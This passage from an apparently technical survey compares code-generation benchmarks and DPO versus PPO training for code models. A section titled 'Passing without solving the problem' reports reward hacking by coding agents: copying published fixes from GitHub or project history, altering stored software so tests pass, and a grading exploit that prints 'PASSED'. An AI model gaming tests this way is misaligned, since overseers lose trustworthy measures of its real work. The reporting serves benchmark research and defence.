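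Suppose 20 of the 1,000 programs are correct and another 80 pass only the public tests. Ten programs chosen at random from all 1,000 include a correct one about 18% of the time, so pass@10 is about 18%. Ten chosen at random from the 100 that pass the public tests include a correct one about 90% of the time, so 10@1k is about 90%. Pass@1,000 is 100%, because submitting every program is certain to include a correct one. The 10@1k score therefore depends on the filtering as well as the policy, and isn't comparable with pass@10 or pass@1,000.

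### The main benchmarks

The oldest sets ask for one short function, and the newest ask an agent to change a large existing codebase.

| Benchmark | Size | Source and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 problems | Researchers wrote short functions with about eight tests each |
| MBPP | 974 problems | Crowdworkers wrote beginners' exercises with three tests each |
| APPS | 10,000 problems, half of them for training | Coding websites, from interview questions to competitions |
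| CodeContests | 165 test problems and about 13,000 for training | Programming competitions, with about 200 tests each |
| LiveCodeBench, versions 1–6 | 1,055 problems | Competitions from May 2023 to May 2025 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 problems | Practical tasks that use software libraries |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 tasks | Real issues in 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | Tasks from SWE-bench that engineers had screened |
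| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 tasks | Longer changes to 11 projects in several languages |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ keep the style of the original benchmarks but add many more tests. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many as HumanEval. Researchers still use both sets to test small models. For instance, *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used them, along with LiveCodeBench, to test a preference-training method on models of about 7 billion parameters.

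SWE-bench takes its tasks from faults reported in projects on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. Its own repair must pass tests that the old code fails, as well as tests that check that nothing else has broken. The projects are unevenly represented, with 850 of the 2,294 tasks coming from the web framework Django (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026).

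SWE-bench tasks need a scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and try again. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, whereas on HumanEval the model usually writes each answer in one pass.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

The short-function sets stopped separating leading models years ago. Anthropic reported 92% on HumanEval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Competition problems no longer separate leading models either. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, in *SWE-IF*, and it solved 85.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems. BigCodeBench was harder for the same generation of models, which scored around 50%.

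The repository-level benchmarks took longer to saturate. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026. On its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired that benchmark and cut it to 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them.

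| Benchmark | Best score | What it still separates |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, all 642 tasks | 99.4% (October 2026) | Eleven systems range from 87.2% to 99.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 51 hard tasks | 98.0% (October 2026) | The same systems range from 52.9% to 98.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 43.5% (summer 2026) | Most tasks remain unsolved |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 34.7% (July 2026) | Three models tie for first place |

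Models with similar scores on the full SWE-Bench Pro V2 can differ widely on its hard tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of 642 tasks (94.9% vs. 93.2%) but much lower on the 51 hard ones (58.8% vs. 88.2%). However, small gaps on the hard tasks mean little because each task counts for about two percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 failed only one, which leaves little room for improvement.

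*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report, gives the result for Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests whether agents can complete business workflows. The previous version, 2.1, is much easier, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0% on it. But Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that resemble hacking or biology, and an older model then takes over. If tasks completed with the older model's help count as failures, the score drops to 79.0%. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can therefore lower its coding score without making it worse at programming.

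### Tests that are too weak or too strict

A weak test accepts wrong programs, as HumanEval's tests for the list function do. The AlphaCode researchers examined accepted solutions by hand and found that about 30% of those on HumanEval and about 60% of those on APPS were wrong. For CodeContests, they generated extra tests by altering existing inputs, which lowered the rate to 4%.

Repository tests have the same problem on a larger scale. One SWE-Bench Pro task, from the flipt project, is to implement a cache, which saves recent results for reuse. Dan and colleagues found that the task's tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

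Tests that are too strict reject correct programs. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a model that fixes the bug using a different name fails. OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of them, the tests required unstated details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features not in the description.

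The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the review covered only tasks that were difficult for o3. The review identified 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the 500, though the unreviewed tasks may include more. A model that scores 97% on the same tests fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of these passes may be good guesses about what the tests require, but others are hard to explain unless the model has seen the answers.

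OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. The next day a LessWrong contributor published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 of its tasks. The most serious example, also from flipt, involves a rule meaning "is not one of". The original programmers implemented the rule backwards and wrote tests to match, so a model has to repeat their mistake to pass.

OpenAI's own audit reached a similar conclusion. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and between them judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

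Dan and colleagues' repair of SWE-Bench Pro affected even more tasks, changing 391 and removing 89, or 66% of the original set. But for 223 of the changed tasks, the only change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests, so 66% overstates the share of tasks that gave wrong verdicts. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something missing from the instructions.

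Their method also shows that a reliable test takes a lot of work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that automated audits had flagged. When one engineer rewrote an instruction, a second, who had not seen the original task or its solution, had to solve the task from the new text alone. They kept the new instruction only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

### Answers in the training data

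Benchmarks built from public code have public answers, which may be in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a solution needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of Django had added a parameter with that name.

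The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns. The company found strong signs of memorisation in all three models. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the description and the exact fix, including line numbers. These examples prove that the models had seen some tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to each model's score.

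LiveCodeBench records when each problem was published, so evaluators can avoid contamination by testing a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. This works for a limited time, since the newest problems in version 6 date from May 2025 and most current models were trained on later data. A few repository benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live, keep collecting new tasks for this reason.

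### Passing without solving the problem

An agent with internet access can look up the answer instead of remembering it. While working on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of these. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, in which closing such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

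*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, reports the same behaviour. Most of one recent Claude model's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the published fix, either on the web or in the project's stored history. The score gap between open and sealed tests was larger for recent Claude models than for an older one, while GPT models had smaller gaps.

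Other shortcuts tamper with the grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro software ran the tests in the sandbox where the agent had just been working. Dan and colleagues got full marks with a script that fixed nothing and only replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Some real agents, working without internet access, altered stored copies of outside software to make the tests pass. The new version applies the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there.

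Such gaps matter most when test results serve as the training reward. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a reinforcement-learning run at the AI company Poolside whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped over a weekend without a matching rise on other benchmarks. The agent had learned to find the reference solution in the project's history. The team blocked this, then found further tricks.

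### What tests leave out

Most tests ignore other qualities besides readability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses training tasks built around six qualities: correctness, security, efficiency, complexity, conciseness and freedom from "code smells" (patterns that suggest poor design). Ordinary tests mainly measure correctness. They catch slow programs only if the inputs are large enough to make them exceed the time limit, and they miss most security faults. For example, a login page that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command may pass every test, even though an attacker could use it to read the whole database.

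Some of these qualities can be checked automatically. Zhong and colleagues chose 30 instructions that programmers typically give, such as keeping lines under 79 characters or limiting the branches in a function, and wrote a program to check each one. They added five instructions to every problem in BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The best model followed all five on only 47% of the BigCodeBench problems when given them in one prompt. The instructions did not change what the programs had to do, but across 31 models, pass@1 on BigCodeBench fell by an average of 5.8% of its original value when the instructions came in one prompt and 9.3% when they came one at a time.

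Senior SWE-Bench uses judge models to assess qualities that are harder to define. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also requires good design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the higher basic rate (56.8% to Fable 5's 46.5%), but Fable 5 had the higher tasteful rate (29.1% to 15.9%). About three weeks later, Snorkel AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, changed the scoring, partly by replacing the single judge with a panel of models. Fable 5 still has the higher tasteful rate, now 34.7% to 29.5%, but the size of GPT-5.5's increase shows how much a score for good design depends on the judge.

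### Human preferences about code

Several projects since 2025 have collected programmers' own choices. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for a popular code editor that showed programmers two suggested continuations of their code and counted the one they accepted as a vote. In total, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The resulting ranking had almost no relation to three test-based benchmarks, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10, but its correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding votes was 0.62.

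These correlations are imprecise. With ten models, a measured value of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. The tasks also differed, since models in the editor mostly had to fill gaps in unfinished code, which many chat models had not learned to do. The programmers typically voted after seven seconds without running the code, so some of their choices may have been mistakes that a test would catch.

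*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last problem with a website that runs both programs and lets visitors play the game or click through the web page before voting. Removing short conversations and those in which no code ran left 4,731 votes.

Seeing the result helps LLM judges too. When Zhuo and colleagues asked models to predict the votes, with ties as a third option, GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time from the code alone and 63.8% when it also saw the output, such as a screenshot. Most other models improved, although one model's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

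Judges do worse when they can't see the output. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on developers' choices in three settings. It counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The best judge matched the developer 68% of the time for code completion, 67% for chat and 56% for edits to existing code, compared with 50% for guessing. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones. A majority of human annotators matched the original developer in 67–83% of cases, but on only 30 examples per setting.

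A benchmark presented as measuring human preference may use a language model as the judge. *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (2024) introduces CodeArena, in which GPT-4o picks the winners. By contrast, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts rate about 3,000 pairs of Python programs that differ in complexity, comments, modularity or readability. They also found that language models often favour one style when it is described in words but the opposite style when they see the code.

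Few studies directly compare automated testing with individual human choices. *WebCraftBench* (2026) scores generated web applications with methods from software testing, and its scores matched human choices on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%). Among the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the two disagreed only once, when the person chose a polished-looking application that crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked.

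Agreement with human ratings also depends on the kind of programming. Zhong and colleagues compared test results (pass@1) and instruction-following with ratings from more than 800,000 coding votes on LMArena. Pass@1 predicted the ratings better for competition problems, but instruction-following had the higher rank correlation for practical tasks, by more than 0.1. A weighted average of the two did best in both cases, but the researchers chose the weights using the same ratings, so the average could not have done worse than either measure alone.

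## What happened when preference methods were tested on code?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues made the best-known comparison of preference-training methods on code. Their largest model scored well above its SFT starting point after PPO and below it after DPO. Several other groups reported that year that DPO improved their code models. The experiments used different problems, answers, labels and settings, and some of these differences explain the disagreement much better than others.

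### Turning test results into rewards and pairs

Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on APPS. They also trained the largest on CodeContests. For PPO, each program received a reward of 10 if it passed all of its problem's tests and 0 if it failed any, so there was no reward model to train or exploit.

APPS doesn't include the preference pairs that DPO needs, so the researchers sampled five programs per problem from the model and used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect ones. They called the method iterative DPO because the latest model can write new programs for another round. For many problems, all five programs failed, so the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer and one of the model's own failed programs as the rejected one.

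On CodeContests they also tried ordinary DPO, using correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than programs the model had generated.

| Problems and model | SFT | DPO on the dataset's pairs | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
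| APPS interview, 34B | 10.1% | – | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS competition, 34B | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures are pass@5 and the CodeContests figures are 10@1k. Of the 165 CodeContests test problems, the PPO model solved about 37 and the SFT model about 25. The model trained with ordinary DPO solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless. PPO did not help models of every size, as the 7B model scored slightly lower after PPO than after SFT at all three APPS difficulty levels.

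The two methods were much closer on conversation. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 100 prompts from HH-RLHF, and it preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Human judges also preferred PPO's answers, by 45% to 29%.

### PPO can fail too

The 44.4% on introductory problems came from a carefully tuned version of PPO. The researchers also reported what happened before each improvement, using the 34B model. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

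| Training | APPS introductory, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| Larger batches | 42.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| Moving reference model | 44.4% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

An advantage is the amount by which an answer did better or worse than expected. Normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard average and spread, which keeps a few unusual results from dominating an update. Normalisation restored most of the lost performance while the batches were still small, so batch size alone does not explain the fall to 18.0%. In the last step, the reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty holds the policy less tightly to its starting point.

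On CodeContests, basic PPO raised pass@10 but lowered pass@1,000. This pattern suggests that training had made the policy's programs less varied.

Basic PPO scored 18.0% on APPS, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO, so a team that tested PPO only in its basic form would have drawn the opposite conclusion, that iterative DPO was the better method.

### Training on answers the model would not write

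Xu and colleagues blame DPO's poor results mainly on a mismatch between the answers in the preference data and the answers the model tends to write. They tested this on safety, using the SafeRLHF data and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In each pair, the chosen answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Separate evaluation models scored the trained policies, with helpfulness measured relative to a model that the dataset's creators had released.

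| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| More SFT on the dataset's safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
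| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The extra SFT made the starting model more like the dataset, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16 percentage points. In the four-round version, the model wrote new answers each round and a reward model labelled them. This made DPO as safe as PPO but far less helpful. Both safety results fit the mismatch explanation.

The filtered runs suggest that the results also depended on which pairs the researchers kept, not only on where the answers came from. Removing pairs of two unsafe answers raised both safety and helpfulness, although the remaining answers still came from other models. Such pairs train the policy to prefer one harmful answer to another. Removing pairs of two safe answers then took away most of the examples about helpfulness, and the helpfulness score collapsed.

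Another experiment tested the effect of a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data on code. Starting from the original 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, DPO reached an average pass@5 of only 0.24% on APPS. Starting from the SFT version, which was closer to the preference data, it reached 12.8%. PPO was much less sensitive to the starting model, reaching 13.8% from the original and 15.1% from the SFT version.

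This explanation is incomplete, because iterative DPO on APPS still did worse than SFT even though it trained on mostly the right kind of data by this account, the model's own programs labeled by tests. Xu and colleagues concluded that DPO struggles on hard programming tasks even when the labels are nearly perfect.

### Six papers in which DPO helped

All six use tests to label the pairs, but they differ in who wrote the programs and the tests.

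In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) started from pretrained models with no SFT. Each model generated 100 programs for each of 384 training problems from MBPP. The researchers kept the problems with at least two passing programs and one failing one, which left between 183 and 261 problems. They drew a new pair of programs for each problem on each pass through the training data.

*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used problems and tests collected from sites such as LeetCode. The model being trained wrote eight programs for each problem, and one that passed the tests was paired with one that failed, giving about 3,000 pairs. In *PLUM* (2024), the model being trained also wrote the programs, but GPT-4 wrote the tests. *PLUM* used DPO and a related method, KTO, for training.

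*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) took both programs and tests from another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Some of the tests were wrong, so the method did not treat every failure as proof of a bug. All programs and tests start with the same score. A program's score then rises when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring programs pass it. The method repeats this calculation ten times. On HumanEval problems, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' true accuracy, compared with 0.61 for judging programs by whether they passed all the generated tests.

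The same group's later Focused-DPO method applies this scoring to programs generated by the model being trained, then finds the stretch of code that separates a correct program from an otherwise similar wrong one. In the list function, the correct program might have `best = numbers[0]` where the wrong one has `best = 0`. Ordinary DPO weights every token equally, while Focused-DPO counts this stretch twice and ignores what follows it in the rejected program. When Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finish partly written programs, it succeeded 90% of the time after the correct version of the stretch and 3% of the time after the wrong one.

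Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, trained on APPS, the benchmark on which Xu and colleagues' DPO had failed. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train a DeepSeek-Coder model on solutions written by GPT-4o, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own programs. Later versions replaced the dataset's tests with generated ones.

The table gives one model's HumanEval pass rate from each paper. The SFT column shows training on correct programs alone.

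| Paper | Starting model | Who wrote the programs in the pairs | Before | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gee and colleagues | CodeLlama 13B | The model itself | 27.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% |
| Miao and colleagues | CodeQwen1.5 7B | The model itself | 82.9% | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| *PLUM* | MagiCoder-S-DS 6.7B | The model itself | 73.2% | – | 80.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CodeDPO | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 31.5% | 39.0% | 42.1% |
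| Jiao and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder 7B v1.5 | The model itself | 75.6% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Focused-DPO | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | The model itself | 91.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The PLUM scores are quoted from the CodeDPO paper. In Jiao and colleagues' row, DPO followed SFT and recovered only part of what SFT had lost on HumanEval. The last row uses the focused method. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 92.1%, one more of the 164 problems solved than before training.

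The gains in the table are smaller and less uniform than "DPO works on code" suggests. These comparisons include no PPO runs, so they don't contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO beat DPO. Miao and colleagues argue that PPO's usual rewards for code are too coarse, because a program with one syntax error gets the same penalty as a program full of them, but they did not train a PPO model to compare. The conflict that needs explaining is that DPO usually beat SFT in these papers but lost to it in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

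### What produced the gains

Preference training can raise a pass rate without teaching the model much about bugs. Gee and colleagues trained models on pairs of correct programs in which the chosen one was faster. For CodeLlama 13B, pass@1 on MBPP rose from 23.7% to 33.5%, almost as much as the 34.1% from pairs of passing and failing programs. The median length of its working programs fell from 223 characters to 116. Before training, the models often added test code or function calls after the answer. A good part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to write only the requested function, a skill at which a pretrained model with no SFT can improve a lot.

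CodeDPO's gains, by contrast, probably came mostly from imitating a stronger model, which wrote the chosen programs. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model only to imitate those programs raised its HumanEval score by 7.5 percentage points. The full method raised it by 10.5, so at most about 30% of the gain came from using rejected programs.

Miao and colleagues' results are better evidence that rejected programs help. Their pairs came from the policy itself, so there was no stronger model to imitate. SFT on the chosen programs raised one of the twelve scores they report and lowered nine, although their text describes it as an improvement. DPO on the same problems raised all twelve, by 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points.

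Zhang and colleagues also tried the Code-Optimise recipe on other models for the CodeDPO paper. It raised DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B from 31.5% to 34.2% on HumanEval but lowered MagiCoder-S-DS, which had already been through extensive SFT, from 73.2% to 68.9%. Because this was a rival group's reproduction, the original authors might have chosen better settings. Still, a recipe based on a few hundred beginners' exercises may do little to improve a model that already writes clean functions.

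### Does difficulty explain the conflict?

Some results suggest but don't establish that DPO helps on easy problems, such as those in HumanEval and MBPP, and fails on hard ones, such as those in CodeContests. In the Focused-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO lowered scores on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems for three of five models. But those scores were already very low, and the largest fall was from 3.4% to 1.9%.

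Jiao and colleagues found nearly the reverse on APPS. Pass@1 rose from 15.4% after SFT to 16.3% after DPO, with gains on interview problems (11.6% to 13.3%) and competition problems (4.1% to 5.3%). Only the introductory score fell, from 37.8% to 36.2%. With MagiCoder-S-DS on LiveCodeBench, CodeDPO helped most on medium problems, raising the pass rate from 10.7% to 16.3%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO did worse than SFT on introductory problems as well as hard ones. Difficulty may worsen the effects of DPO's weaknesses, but it can't be the main cause.

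The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict either. Xu and colleagues used pass@5, while most of the favourable papers used pass@1, which can rise even when a model's programs become less varied. However, when Gee and colleagues trained four models on pairs of passing and failing programs, both pass@1 and pass@100 rose for every model on both benchmarks.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

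Miao and colleagues tested the mismatch explanation directly by training each of two models twice, once on pairs of its own programs and once on pairs of the other model's programs.

| Model and benchmark | Before DPO | On-policy pairs | Off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, HumanEval+ | 77.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B, MBPP+ | 66.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, HumanEval+ | 70.7% | 73.2% | 69.5% |
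| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, MBPP+ | 65.1% | 67.7% | 64.0% |

On-policy pairs did better in every case. The DeepSeek result is more striking, because training on pairs from CodeQwen, the stronger coding model, left DeepSeek worse than before. Evidently, a stronger model doesn't always produce better pairs. But some of the gaps amount to only a few problems, and the experiment covers two models with one run of each kind.

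CodeDPO is the obvious counterexample, with large gains from another model's programs. Its loss function offers a likely reason. Alongside the DPO loss, Zhang and colleagues added an SFT loss on the chosen program:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. With DPO alone, both programs can become less probable. The added term penalises any fall in the chosen program's probability, so it moves the policy towards working code it would not otherwise have written. This has some of the same effect as the extra SFT in the safety experiment.

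This helps to explain the 0% on CodeContests, where Xu and colleagues combined off-policy pairs with the plain DPO loss. It may also explain the weak results of iterative DPO on APPS. When all five samples failed, the chosen program came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, so the model could reduce its loss by learning to distinguish its own style from other people's, regardless of the bug. Jiao and colleagues formed pairs only from programs the model had written, and their scores on APPS went up. No experiment isolates the effect of where the pairs came from, and the two studies also used different models and SFT data, but the source of the pairs is the clearest contrast between their DPO runs.

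### The quality of the labels

Training on badly chosen preference pairs can make a model much worse at coding. In the CodeDPO experiments, choosing the two programs in each pair at random lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 31.5% to 21.3%. Requiring the chosen program to pass every generated test raised the score to 34.8%, and the mutual scoring method raised it to 42.1%. All these versions started with programs from the same source, so the gap of more than 20 percentage points between random selection and mutual scoring came from the labels.

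The feedback from the APPS tests was less accurate than Xu and colleagues suggest when they describe it as nearly perfect. The training problems have only about five tests each, and the AlphaCode researchers had found that many programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. But PPO improved using the same tests, so weak tests alone can't explain DPO's failure.

Jiao and colleagues' generated tests show how a large number of tests can make up for errors in individual ones. A language model writes the inputs, several programs run on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected answer. When the policy is weak, that answer can be wrong. For example, if seven of ten functions for finding the largest number in a list start from `best = 0`, those seven return 0 for −5, −2 and −9, and the three that correctly return −2 fail the test. When the expected answers came from the policy's own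 programs, only 63% of the tests were right.

Even so, training on about ten of these tests per problem gave 17.4% on APPS, compared with 16.9% for the same method with the dataset's five. Both runs also used pairs of partly written programs, unlike the run that scored 16.3%. A program could count as correct without passing every generated test, so one wrong test did not necessarily spoil a pair. When the researchers cut the number of generated tests to match the dataset's, the score dropped to 14.8%, below SFT. Two further rounds with more problems raised the best score to 19.1%.

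### Tuning

Changing PPO's settings moved its score on introductory APPS problems by 26 percentage points, more than twice the final gap between PPO and DPO. DPO might have similar room for improvement. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO. With the 13-billion-parameter model, they also tried three values of β, which moved the average APPS score by only about half a percentage point. They kept one learning rate and did not add an SFT loss. They trained DPO for only one pass over the code data because its performance was deteriorating. They ran PPO for 16 passes and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems.

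Some of the favourable papers found that results depended on the training settings. Gee and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model did better when it saw a new pair for each problem on every pass than when the pairs stayed fixed, which the researchers attribute to less overfitting. In the Focused-DPO experiments, counting the critical stretch of code five times instead of twice lowered the HumanEval+ score from 87.8% to 76.8%. These results make it hard to judge DPO from one set of runs.

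The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Training on off-policy pairs with the plain DPO loss explains the worst failure, and the dataset solutions mixed into the APPS pairs may explain part of the milder one. Less thorough tuning could have made both worse, so it remains unclear whether well-tuned DPO could have matched PPO on competition problems.

### When imitation is enough

If every problem has a known correct program, a model might do as well by copying it as by learning from preferences. Yin and colleagues tested this idea in 2025. They predicted that SFT would be enough for qualities with a checkable right answer, such as correctness, security and freedom from code smells. They expected SFT followed by DPO to do best on efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where a better program than any in the data may exist.

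They built pairs from APPS using human solutions and programs from three larger models, so the data were off-policy for the six models they trained. The pass@5 results on 500 held-out problems support the first prediction:

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
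| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

SFT beat DPO alone for all six models, and adding DPO after SFT never improved the overall score. SFT's lead over DPO was wider for security. SFT raised Qwen 7B's share of secure programs from 70.2% to 86.8%, while DPO raised it only to 71.9%.

The second prediction has weaker support. A program counted as efficient if it was correct and ran faster than the dataset's own solution. The combined method solved more problems efficiently for four of the six models, but only one or two more out of 500, and for MagiCoder it solved 13 fewer. Among programs that passed all tests, the share of efficient ones did rise for five models, so DPO seems to have made working programs faster while sometimes making fewer programs work. When programs had to be both simple and correct, SFT alone did better for five of the six models.

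These results also depend on the off-policy data. SFT benefits from imitating solutions by people and larger models, while DPO has to handle the mismatch between those solutions and the model's own output. Miao and colleagues used the models' own programs and found the opposite ranking, with DPO ahead of SFT. Whether SFT "is enough" therefore depends on both where the answers came from and whether a right answer exists.

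### Learning directly from test results

Since 2025, much of the work on training code models has moved to reinforcement learning on test results, the approach Xu and colleagues took with PPO. *RLPF* (2026) describes this approach as important, with rewards that typically come from running the program. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, so it needs no separate model to predict the expected reward.

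With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from a problem if every program in the group fails, because they all score zero. Iterative DPO had the same difficulty, which Xu and colleagues addressed by adding outside solutions. Reinforcement learning can instead give partial credit by rewarding the share of tests passed. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) lists this reward among the most widely used.

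A related experiment suggests how much partial credit can matter. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to write code that a proof checker can verify, with a reward based on how many of the required conditions a program satisfies. The success rate on code generation was 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for an all-or-nothing reward. On a second task, repairing the annotations that the checker relies on, the gap was much smaller, at 76.7% to 75.2%. SFT on finished proofs made the model worse at both tasks, perhaps because a finished proof doesn't show what to try when the current attempt is failing. The experiment didn't use preference pairs, so it is only indirect evidence about DPO.

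Better tests help this kind of training too. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised tests in response to the programs that candidate models wrote, making the tests harder and better at separating right programs from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning on the resulting 22,000 problems raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.2 percentage points. This gain is relative to the starting model, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning outperforms DPO with the same tests.

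The CodeDPO and Focused-DPO papers both suggest that training on stored pairs can match online reinforcement learning at lower cost, but acknowledge that they did not compare the two thoroughly. Xu and colleagues did compare them, but with Code Llama models from 2023 and a DPO recipe that later work has improved.

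## Can a model fit the preference labels and get worse?

Xu and colleagues limited DPO to one pass over their code data because the policy was getting worse. The DPO loss doesn't reliably show when this happens, because it measures how well the policy fits the preference labels, and that fit can keep improving while the policy's own answers get worse.

### A single label looks like certainty

For each pair, the DPO loss depends on one number, the log-ratio gap g. This is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, minus the change in the rejected answer's:

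$$g = \Delta_\pi(y_c) - \Delta_\pi(y_r), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta g)$$

For the half-trained policy in the list-function example, g was 2 − (−3), or 5.

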